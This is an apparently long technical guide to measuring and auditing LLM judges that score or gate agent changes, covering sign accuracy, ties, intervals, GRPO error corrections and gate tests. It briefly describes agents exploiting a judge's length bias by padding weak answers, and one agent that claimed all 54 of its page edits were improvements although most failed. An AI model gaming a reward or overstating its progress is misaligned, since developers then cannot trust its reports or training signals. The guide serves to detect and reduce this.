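Developers can use several human ratings per item to set a realistic target for a judge's sign accuracy. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* tests one human rater's scores against gold labels from the remaining raters. A developer can calculate an expert's sign accuracy in the same way. If a single expert matches the rest of the panel on 78% of pairs, a judge that reaches 75% performs about as well as another expert would.

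A stronger LLM judge can label thousands of pairs, but it may share the weaker judge's biases. Shared errors raise the weaker judge's measured accuracy, while independent errors move it towards 50%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two LLM judges matched each other exactly on 82.0% of comparisons but matched people on only about 64%. Scoring one judge against the other's labels would have given a much higher accuracy than scoring it against human labels. Experts should therefore check at least a sample of the stronger judge's labels, including some on which the two models agree.

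### A worked case: 74%, 85% or 50%

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public dataset in which GPT-4.1-nano, as the judge, and GPT-5, as the source of gold labels, scored 480 answers from a base version of a chatbot. The judge's scores were a poor measure of quality. Their correlation with the gold scores was 0.39, and 61.0% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85.

Sood then subtracted one score from another to get judge margins. Of all possible pairs of the 480 answers, 111,400 had different gold scores. When the judge margin wasn't zero, its sign was right 73.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right gives 64.1%, which implies the judge tied on about 40% of these pairs.

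Most of those pairs were of answers to different prompts, so they don't resemble the comparisons in a training run. A smaller test of 49 pairs compared the base version with three others on the same prompts. The judge tied on 46.9% of them and was right on 84.6% of the other 26, with a 95% interval of 66.5% to 93.8%. The counts below follow from Sood's percentages.

| Base version against | Pairs | Ties | Right when not tied | Ties dropped | Ties as half | Ties as errors |
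|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| "Parallel universe" prompt | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 57% | 27% |
| Unhelpful version | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| All | 49 | 23 | 22 of 26 | 85% | 68% | 45% |

Changing the tie rule alone moves the total from 45% to 85%, but the mix of opponents matters more. Eighteen of the 22 correct verdicts came from pairs with the unhelpful version, which lost to the base version on every prompt. Without those pairs, the judge was right on 4 of 8 untied pairs, and counting ties as half also gave 50%. These remaining pairs give no evidence that the judge can order answers of similar quality, which GRPO and most gates require. They don't show that the judge is useless either, because the interval for 4 of 8 runs from 22% to 78%.

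The mean margins look no better. On average, the judge preferred the base version to the "parallel universe" version by 0.007, whereas the gold scores favoured the "parallel universe" version by 0.087. The judge also had the wrong sign for the clone, where the true difference was almost zero. Each comparison used only 14 or 15 prompts, so both errors could be due to chance.

Sood concludes that the judge is better at picking the winner of a pair than at measuring quality, and that evaluations should preserve its ties on close pairs because they are informative. The conclusion about ties is sound, but the one about picking winners rests mainly on pairs that were easy or that compared responses to different prompts.

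### Intervals when pairs overlap

For N independent pairs and an observed share p, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2N ± z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

This interval works for sign consistency, and for sign accuracy when every pair counts as right or wrong. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it never extends below 0 or above 1.

The formula fails when pairs share a response or a prompt. In Sood's larger test, each answer appeared in about 464 pairs, so one badly scored answer could produce hundreds of errors. Sood therefore gives no interval for the 73.6%. Treating the untied pairs as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But the 480 answers can form only 240 pairs with no answer in common, which would give a margin of about 5.6 points. The real uncertainty lies between these two figures.

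Training groups have the same problem on a smaller scale. Four attempts make six pairs, and misjudging one attempt can reverse three of them. Attempts at the same task also share whatever makes that task hard to judge. A rough correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of pairs per task and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on pairs from the same task. With 40 tasks, six pairs each and ρ = 0.2, the 240 pairs give about as much information as 120 independent pairs. If the observed accuracy is 65%, the margin of error grows from 6 points to 8.5.

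Resampling whole tasks avoids having to estimate ρ:

1. Draw as many tasks as the test contains, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the pairs from each drawn task together and recalculate sign accuracy.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* uses this method with 20,000 draws. The method works with any tie rule or weighting, but it needs a reasonable number of tasks. In their study of length bias, Xu and colleagues warn that resampling only five sets of answers gives intervals that are too narrow. With five sets, even a perfect record can't reach the usual 5% significance level in an exact test.

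### When averaging rescues a poor judge

Suppose a child agent is better than its parent by δ, and the judge adds a bias b to the child's margin. If single margins have a standard deviation of s, the mean of n independent margins is approximately normal, with mean δ + b and standard deviation s/√n. When δ is positive, the probability that the mean has the right sign is

P(right sign) = Φ(√n × (δ + b)/s)

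where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For δ = 0.05 and s = 0.5, this gives:

| Comparisons | No bias | Bias of −0.03 | Bias of −0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 1,600 | >0.99 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Without bias, a judge that is barely better than a coin toss on one comparison becomes reliable over 400. A bias of −0.03 is smaller than the true gain, so the judge still becomes reliable, but it needs about 1,700 comparisons to reach 95% reliability instead of about 270. A bias of −0.08 outweighs the gain, so each additional comparison makes the judge more likely to get the sign wrong.

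On single comparisons, the unbiased judge and the badly biased one have similar sign accuracy, at 54% and 48%. Measuring sign accuracy to within 3 points takes about 1,070 independent gold-labelled pairs, so a developer can't tell which judge they have from only 50 or 100. Tests aimed at a specific bias, such as the padding test, can detect a problem with far fewer pairs.

Only the difference in bias between the two agents matters for ranking them. Mishler points out in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that an evaluator can score everything too high and still rank agents correctly, as long as it doesn't favour the worse agent by more than the true gap between them. For example, extra credit for polish doesn't affect the comparison if both agents write equally polished answers, but it skews the comparison if only one does.

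Mishler's article, on the blog of the software company TensorZero, also shows how much averaging can help. It reports tests of 25 agents on each of five tasks, with 50 attempts per agent. In the word game Wordle, the evaluator's scores for single attempts by the same agent had a correlation of 0.41 with the true results, but agents' average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their average true results. Across the 300 pairs of agents, the agent with the higher average score was the better one 87% of the time in Wordle and 97% in a grid navigation task, but only 64% in business management and in one data extraction task. The agents used different models and prompts, so the gaps between them were probably larger than those between a parent and its child.

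Better human labels and more test data would have only slightly reduced the error rates of the automatic metrics that Wei and Jia studied. BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference text, picked the wrong system in 10.2% of pairs. With perfect human labels and unlimited test data, it would still have picked the wrong one in 8.6%. For ROUGE, on summaries, the error rate would have fallen only from 29.6% to 29.4%. These metrics are older and simpler than LLM judges, but the calculation works for any evaluator.

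If gold labels are available, a developer can estimate the bias and subtract it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra works for pairs without ties. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks the child when the child is better, and q₀ the probability that it picks the parent when the parent is better. If the judge picks the child on a share p of pairs, the estimated share on which the child is really better is

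θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and the judge picks the child on 57% of pairs, then θ = 0.27/0.6 = 45%, so the parent is better more often. The raw verdicts had the wrong sign even though the judge was usually right about both kinds of pair. The interval for θ must include the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁ as well as in p, and dividing by 0.6 widens it further. The correction also assumes that q₀ and q₁ stay the same for the pairs being judged, but they could change if the agent's style does.

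### A screen that needs no gold labels

Before paying for gold labels, a developer can check whether the judge's scores distinguish between attempts at the same task. The developer compares how much the scores vary across different attempts with how much they vary when the judge scores the same attempt more than once.

One standard way to express this comparison is the ratio

R = variance between attempts / (variance between attempts + variance between repeats)

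Suppose a judge scores each attempt at a task five times. The repeated scores of one attempt have a variance of 0.25, and the attempts' average scores have a variance of 0.30. Noise contributes 0.25/5 = 0.05 to the variance of the averages, so the remaining 0.25 comes from differences between the judge's expected scores for the attempts. R is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

If scores are roughly normal, R also predicts sign consistency across repeated scoring:

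sign consistency = ½ + arcsin(R)/π

When R is 0.5, sign consistency is 67%, so a second round of scoring would reverse the order of one pair in three. Averaging the scores from k calls raises R to kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). With five calls, R rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and sign consistency rises to 81%.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* used this rule to compare formats, with the correlation between two judges in place of R. The correlation was 0.36 for separate scores on two of its criteria and 0.71 for direct comparisons. Reaching 0.8 would take about seven calls per candidate with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons.

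A low R can mean either that the judge is too noisy or that the attempts are equally good, in which case no judge could separate them. Adding a few deliberately flawed attempts helps to distinguish the two cases, because a usable judge should score the flawed ones clearly lower.

A high R does not prove that a judge is accurate. A judge that only counted words would pass with R = 1, because its scores would not vary between repeats but would vary widely between attempts. The screen uses few enough resources to run on every candidate judge and prompt, so the gold labels can be saved for those that pass.

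## What wrong signs do to reinforcement learning

GRPO makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. A judge's error therefore does the most damage when it moves an attempt's reward to the wrong side of that average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such wrong signs are often why a reward keeps rising in training while true quality stalls or falls.

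### From one error to a wrong update

Suppose eight attempts at a task deserve an average score of 6, and one of them deserves a 5. Its true gap from the average is −1. If the judge scores this attempt e points too high and the others correctly, the average rises by e/8, and the measured gap is

−1 + e × (1 − 1/8)

The gap turns positive once e exceeds about 1.14, so an error slightly larger than the true gap flips the advantage's sign. To a first approximation, an update changes the attempt's log-probability by the advantage times a number that can't be negative. The worse attempt therefore becomes more likely, and the agent will produce similar ones more often. If the judge makes the same mistake on those, training reinforces them too.

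In practice, a judge makes some error on every attempt. Zheng and colleagues, in their study of group travel plans, calculated how often the sign survives if the errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Each attempt's error is partly cancelled by its own contribution to the average, which leaves a variance of σ²(1 − 1/G) in a group of G attempts. For an attempt whose true gap is one standard deviation of the group's true rewards,

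P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the true rewards within the group divided by σ². With G = 8, the probability is Φ(1/0.935) = 0.86 at an SNR of 1 and Φ(0.5/0.935) = 0.70 at an SNR of 0.25.

Many attempts are closer to the average than that, and their signs are less reliable. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for an attempt a quarter of a standard deviation from the average, and for all attempts together, assuming their true quality is normally distributed.

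| SNR (G = 8) | One standard deviation away | A quarter of one away | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Changing the group size barely helps. At an SNR of 1, the first figure is 0.88 for groups of four and 0.85 for groups of sixteen. Averaging several independent judge calls per attempt works better, because four calls cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the SNR from 0.25 to 1. The SNR falls during training even if the judge stays the same. When the spread of true quality within a group halves, the SNR drops to a quarter.

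### Why length bias breaks the formula

Zheng and colleagues call their formula a best case, partly because errors on attempts at the same prompt tend to be correlated. GRPO cancels any error that all attempts in a group share, so correlation isn't always harmful. Errors are dangerous when they depend on something that differs between attempts, such as length.

Two judges with an SNR of 1 can make different kinds of errors. One judge's errors are random. The other's have the same typical size but are proportional to how much longer or shorter an attempt is than the group's average. If length is unrelated to quality, both judges get about 76% of the signs right. The first judge's wrong signs fall on long and short attempts alike, so they roughly cancel over thousands of groups. With the second judge, every poor attempt that wrongly gets a positive advantage is longer than average, and every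 good attempt that wrongly gets a negative one is shorter, so each update also pushes the model towards longer answers.

The second judge's sign accuracy will fall if the agent learns to pad its weak attempts, since length and quality are then negatively correlated.

### Correcting for known error rates

A judge that gives pass-or-fail rewards has a false-positive rate ρ⁺, the share of wrong answers it passes, and a false-negative rate ρ⁻, the share of right answers it fails. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows how these errors affect Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If both rates are the same for every attempt at a prompt, the errors multiply the expected update from the reward by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, so the update still points in the right direction as long as the rates sum to less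 than 1.

If the judge's false positive and false negative rates are 20% and 30%, the update is half as strong as it would be with a perfect judge. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't shrink with it, so the agent settles at a lower accuracy. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, training makes the agent less accurate.

Their correction has four steps:

1. Set aside some tasks with known answers (20% in their experiments) and corrupt half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers or adding bugs.
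2. Have the judge mark all of these answers, and count its false positives and false negatives.
3. During training, replace each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).
4. Subtract the group's average to get the advantage. For ordinary GRPO, also divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards, which comes from subtracting the variance caused by the judge's errors.

If the judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 30% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. A right answer then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they would with a perfect judge. GRPO needs the special divisor because dividing by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards would undo the third step.

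The correction changes the strength of the update but doesn't fix any wrong signs. All passes in a group still share one reward and all fails share another, so each attempt stays on the same side of the average. In Dr.GRPO with one pair of rates for all prompts, the correction in the example doubles every advantage, which is equivalent to halving the penalty and doubling the learning rate. A developer should therefore check whether tuning those two settings gives the same benefit.

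El Mansouri and colleagues first tested the method on school maths problems by flipping correct rewards at known rates. The table shows final accuracy (%) with Dr.GRPO.

| Model | False positives, false negatives | No errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5%, 15% | 74.3 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20%, 30% | 74.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
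| Llama-3.2-1B | 5%, 15% | 65.7 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20%, 30% | 65.7 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

At the two lower pairs of error rates in the table, Llama did better with corrected errors than with no errors. At the highest rates, it did far worse. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Alternatively, stronger updates may have suited this model.

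Later experiments used real reward models with estimated error rates. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, rising from 52.5% to 59.2% with a reward model that passed 2% of wrong answers and failed 39% of right ones. On programming tasks, where the reward model passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Some of the smaller gains may be chance. In two GRPO runs, they applied the third step but kept the usual division, which they argue leaves every advantage unchanged. Accuracy still differed from the uncorrected runs, by −3.7 points with one reward model and +0.8 with the other. The full correction gained less than three points in the same two comparisons.

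The correction's main weakness with an LLM judge is that it assumes fixed error rates. A judge with a length bias passes long wrong answers more often than short ones, and the correction doesn't remove that advantage. Deliberately corrupted answers may also be easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

### Giving less weight to fragile signs

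Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, does act on individual signs. It applies to reward models that turn an attempt into a list of numbers, its features, and then compute the score as a weighted sum of them. For each attempt, the method calculates how far the weights would have to move before the advantage changed sign. This distance is the attempt's radius:

radius = |advantage| / distance between the attempt's features and the group's average features

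An attempt has a small radius if it scores close to the average or if its features are unusual for the group. In each training step, the method does the following:

1. Score every attempt in the batch and save its features.
2. Compute each attempt's advantage as in Dr.GRPO, and its radius.
3. Choose a threshold ε so that a fixed share of the radii, such as 40%, fall below it.
4. Multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/radius.

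Suppose two attempts have advantages of 0.6 and 0.1, and the features of both are 2 units from the group's average. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.67 and −1, so the method shrinks the first advantage to 0.4 and reverses the second to −0.1. With the threshold set at 40%, it reverses the sign of the advantage for 40% of the attempts in the batch.

Reversing so many signs is hard to justify by accuracy alone. If a fragile sign is right even 55% of the time, reversing it makes it wrong 55% of the time. The method may help partly because it reduces every large advantage in proportion to how unusual the attempt's features are.

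The experiments trained small models on summaries and on general instructions. A stronger reward model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger models, provided the gold labels. The table gives the percentage of outputs that beat a human-written reference. The last column shows the best of three other methods designed to resist reward hacking.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best other method |
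|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six comparisons and took about as long per training step as Dr.GRPO. On the instruction tasks, ordinary Dr.GRPO made both models worse than they were before training. SignCert-PO's gain shrank as the reward model was given more preference data to learn from.

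The experiments also support the assumption about signs. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the share of advantages with the wrong sign grew during Dr.GRPO training but stayed substantially lower with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very small, quality collapsed with both methods. They chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, so a developer who wants similar results needs some gold labels.

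A developer can't use SignCert-PO with a judge behind an API, because it requires the model's internal features. A rough substitute would be to call the judge several times per attempt and shrink any advantage that is small compared with its standard error, but these experiments didn't test that. Neither approach would catch a strong length bias, because a judge that reliably gives padded attempts high scores produces wrong signs that aren't fragile.

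### Accuracy and the spread of rewards

Razin and colleagues prove that a judge with higher sign accuracy does not necessarily train a better agent, despite the harm that wrong signs do. Their theory concerns reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs between outputs that the model is likely to produce. The minimum time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold.

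Sign accuracy does not account for the size of the score differences. Training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward that ranks every pair correctly, if it gives all likely outputs nearly the same score. Training can be much faster with a reward that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one excellent output far above the rest.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia-2.8B model with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They built five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the Pythia model itself. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by compressing the gold reward while keeping its rankings.

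| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

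The compressed gold reward improved true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models outperformed the gold reward itself. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect rewards and sometimes fell.

Across the six rewards other than the gold reward, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary judges, because the six include a perfectly accurate reward designed to make learning slow. Variance and accuracy on the model's own outputs rank the five trained reward models identically, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Accuracy on other outputs ranks them in almost the reverse order, so a developer who relied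 on a benchmark of other models' answers would have preferred the reward models that were worst at judging this model's outputs.

The result applies less directly to GRPO, which cancels any uniform compression of the scores when it divides by their standard deviation. A small spread still harms GRPO training when the judge's random errors are large by comparison (a low SNR), or when the judge rounds nearly equal attempts to the same score.

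A wide spread in rewards isn't enough for good training either. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several language models, the least accurate one had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in true quality. Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

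Pairwise accuracy also counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm than others. Suppose four attempts deserve scores of 2, 3, 8 and 9. One judge swaps the scores of the two worst attempts, and another swaps those of the middle two. Both rank five of the six pairs correctly. The first judge still gets every advantage sign right, because the two worst attempts stay below average, but the second gets two of the four signs wrong.

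Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training:

- **Harmful:** a poor output that the model often produces gets a high or middling reward.
- **Harmless:** the output's reward is wrong but still below average, or the model almost never produces the output.
- **Helpful:** a mediocre output gets a low reward when the model produces it much more often than an excellent one.

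The last case arises because how strongly training reinforces an output depends on its probability as well as its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose an excellent output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training reinforces the mediocre output with a strength of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times the excellent output's 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The model first learns to produce the mediocre output and can keep producing it for a long time. An error that gives the mediocre output a low reward prevents this.

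Their proof uses a simplified model with exact gradients, but the same trap appeared in a GRPO experiment in which Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting constraints at once. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only if the answer met both. When the untrained model met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward could teach both. When it met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, half points succeeded and the strict reward failed. A judge that scores agents against a checklist gives partial credit in the same way, so a developer should check whether the agent keeps improving on the harder items.

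Shang and colleagues used their categories to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse output still scores below the model's average reward. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared both harm-aware and ordinary accuracy with the gain in true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better, but its correlations with the gain stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Neither measure was a reliable way to choose the best of the 13 reward models.

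### Ties and the agents they produce

The experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* are closer to how LLM judges are used in practice. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers per question. A Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B judge marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained models on two test sets per subject. The table shows two changes to the judging format that roughly doubled the number of ties when training Qwen3-1.7B.

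| Subject and judge | Format | Tied pairs | Groups with uniform rewards | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B | Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261, 0.321 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-20B | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262, 0.323 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558, 0.516 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-3B | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547, 0.494 |

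In medicine, the judge that gave only verdicts provided no training signal on more than a third of the groups, yet the trained model did just as well. In science, the extra ties came with lower test scores. But marking all criteria in one call also made the smaller judge pass more criteria that it should have failed, so wrong verdicts, rather than ties, may have lowered the scores.

Another comparison suggests that extra ties don't necessarily make training worse. When the Qwen2.5-3B judge gave its verdict before its critique instead of after, ties became more common in all four training settings, but the trained models improved on all eight test scores.

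The same study reports that lower measured accuracy can accompany better training results. When GPT-OSS-20B used ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the trained models scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the study gives ratings partial credit for near misses but marks true-or-false verdicts only right or wrong. The figures also measure how well verdicts on single criteria match labels from three stronger language models, not how often the judge picks the better of two answers.

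Consistency didn't guarantee better training either. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, scoring travel plans on five fixed criteria was much more stable than giving one overall score. When plans for eight travellers were reworded or rearranged, the score variance was 0.82 with the fixed criteria and 1.57 with the overall score. Yet the agent trained on the fixed criteria had a slightly lower traveller utility score than the agent trained on the overall score, 6.31 against 6.50. The best agent reached 7.07 with a reward that scored the plan separately for each traveller and combined the scores using preset weights. That reward also used programs to check facts and constraints, so the improvement can't be credited to stability alone.

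### Sign accuracy as a screen

These results argue against choosing a judge with 72% sign accuracy over one with 68% for that reason alone. They don't make sign accuracy useless. For pass-or-fail rewards, it is directly related to the strength of the training signal. If a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one and ties count as half, its sign accuracy is 1 − (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)/2. The factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ from El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis therefore equals

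2 × sign accuracy − 1

A judge with 75% sign accuracy preserves half of the signal, one with 60% preserves a fifth, and one with 50% preserves none. Below 50%, a wider spread of scores moves the agent in the wrong direction faster. These figures assume that the judge's errors don't depend on features such as length, so the judge must also pass the tests for bias.

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, an average of reward variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in true quality, with a correlation of 0.94. Models trained with more accurate rewards usually reached the same true quality while moving less far from their starting point.

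A developer can use sign accuracy to reject judges that are close to chance on the current agent's attempts. If gold scores are available for whole groups, the developer can also count how often the judge puts an attempt on the wrong side of the group's average, since that side determines whether GRPO makes the attempt more or less likely. The developer can then compare the remaining judges by their ties and SNR, and finally by short training runs scored with gold labels.

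Accuracy matters more when the judge only selects among finished outputs. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for picking the best of several answers, however small the differences between its scores. The same applies to a gate, which also selects.

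## Auditing a judge that accepts or rejects changes to an agent

When a judge accepts or rejects changes to an agent's prompt, code or skill file (written procedures that the agent follows), a single wrong verdict can determine which version is kept.

### Two errors with different costs

A judge can accept a change that makes the agent worse (a false acceptance) or reject one that would have made it better (a false rejection). False rejections usually do less harm, because the program can propose a similar change later. After a false acceptance, later changes build on the worse version.

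*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied a gate that accepts any skill-file edit raising the average validation score. Across five benchmarks and four models, accepted edits made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks it could already solve. The average didn't reveal these losses because the same edits also helped the agent solve new tasks. This gate used automatic task checks, so an LLM judge would add its own errors to this problem.

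Their alternative runs both versions of the agent on the same tasks and counts a win when only the new version succeeds and a loss when only the old one does. If a loss does λ times as much harm as a win does good, a change has a net benefit only when wins make up more than λ/(1 + λ) of all wins and losses. This threshold is one-half when λ = 1 and two-thirds when λ = 2. The gate accepts a change only if a binomial test shows that the share of wins is reliably above the threshold. It also limits how many previously solved tasks a change may break.

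With equal costs, five wins and three losses aren't enough to accept an edit, because coin flips would give at least five wins out of eight 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses are enough, because coin flips would give that result only 0.4% of the time. In tests with the same number of proposed edits, this gate broke fewer solved tasks than the simple gate in 19 of 20 settings and the same number in the other. Final scores were 8.7 points higher on average.

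A developer can apply the same test to a judge's votes, leaving out ties. Three votes are too few to pass at the usual 5% level, because a fair coin produces three wins in a row 12.5% of the time. The smallest result that passes is five wins and no losses. The test protects only against chance, so a padded version can still pass if a judge with a strong length bias votes for it eight times out of eight.

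*EvoSkill v2* (2026) describes a system with no rejection step, because sampling noise could flip any decision to accept or reject a change. The system keeps every earlier skill set and the attempts made with it, so the optimizer can check what an edit made worse and undo the edit later. Validation scores were higher at the end than at the start in all six runs, and in four the last version was the best or tied for best. False acceptances therefore do less harm when the system can detect and reverse them. But if an LLM judge is the only source of evidence, the bias that let a bad change in may also hide the damage.

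The number of bad changes the judge accepts also depends on how many bad changes the program proposes. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals improve the agent and 80 make it worse, and the judge classifies 75% of each group correctly. It accepts 15 good changes and 20 bad ones, so 57% of the accepted changes are bad. A developer should report this share as well as the false-acceptance rate, which is 25% here.

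*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent edited a sign-up page and simulated users determined the true gain. The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, so a gate that relied on its claims accepted all of them, but 56% failed to increase sign-ups. A stronger model then judged the changes by reading the page, the edit and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% were regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

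On another task, where the judge could verify success from the agent's output, the same judge accepted no false progress. The sign-up judge therefore probably struggled mainly because it lacked information. The simulator calculated sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps, using a formula the judge couldn't see. When a gate used the true sign-up counts, an agent told only whether each change was accepted did almost as well as one also given the numbers (110 sign-ups against 113).

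### The pairwise validator study

Liu and colleagues directly tested paired comparison at a gate, using a pairwise validator with the gate rule described in the first section. Most of their experiments used GEPA, a program that evolves prompts. Five agent set-ups worked on four tasks: answering multi-step questions (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer) and removing private information from text (PUPA). In the main experiments, the agent's own model was also the judge.

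The study compared six judge variants with a baseline of GEPA using its normal task reward. In Direct, the judge saw only the input and the two outputs. Two few-shot variants added three worked examples, one with their rewards and one without. Adaptive Focus switched between three sets of criteria during the run. In Plain Elo and Soft Elo, the judge's verdicts also updated a chess-style rating that determined which version to modify next.

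The best of the six judge variants matched or beat the baseline in all 20 combinations of agent and task. This comparison favors the judge variants, because they had six chances per combination and the baseline had one. If all seven methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of the six would still beat the baseline six times out of seven, or in about 17 of 20 combinations. The table compares each variant with the baseline separately, using the paper's scores.

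| Variant | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11 | 1 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Few-shot without rewards | 8 | 0 | 12 | −1.2 |
| Few-shot with rewards | 13 | 1 | 6 | +3.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | 17 | 0 | 3 | +3.2 |
| Plain Elo | 11 | 2 | 7 | +0.7 |
| Soft Elo | 12 | 1 | 7 | +0.6 |

Adaptive Focus has the strongest record. Twenty flips of a fair coin would split 17 to 3 or more unevenly only about once in 390 tries, although the 20 results aren't independent because they share tasks and agents. The plain judge in Direct was about as good as the task reward, so it would still be useful where no reward exists.

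The scores are noisy because the test sets for these tasks contain only 30 to 50 examples. Three runs of Soft Elo with the same settings scored 57.6, 68.4 and 61.2 on HotpotQA. In the main results, few-shot with rewards scored 75.5 on HotpotQA with the Gemma-4 agent, just below the baseline's 75.7. It scored 80.6 in another part of the study with the same number of examples.

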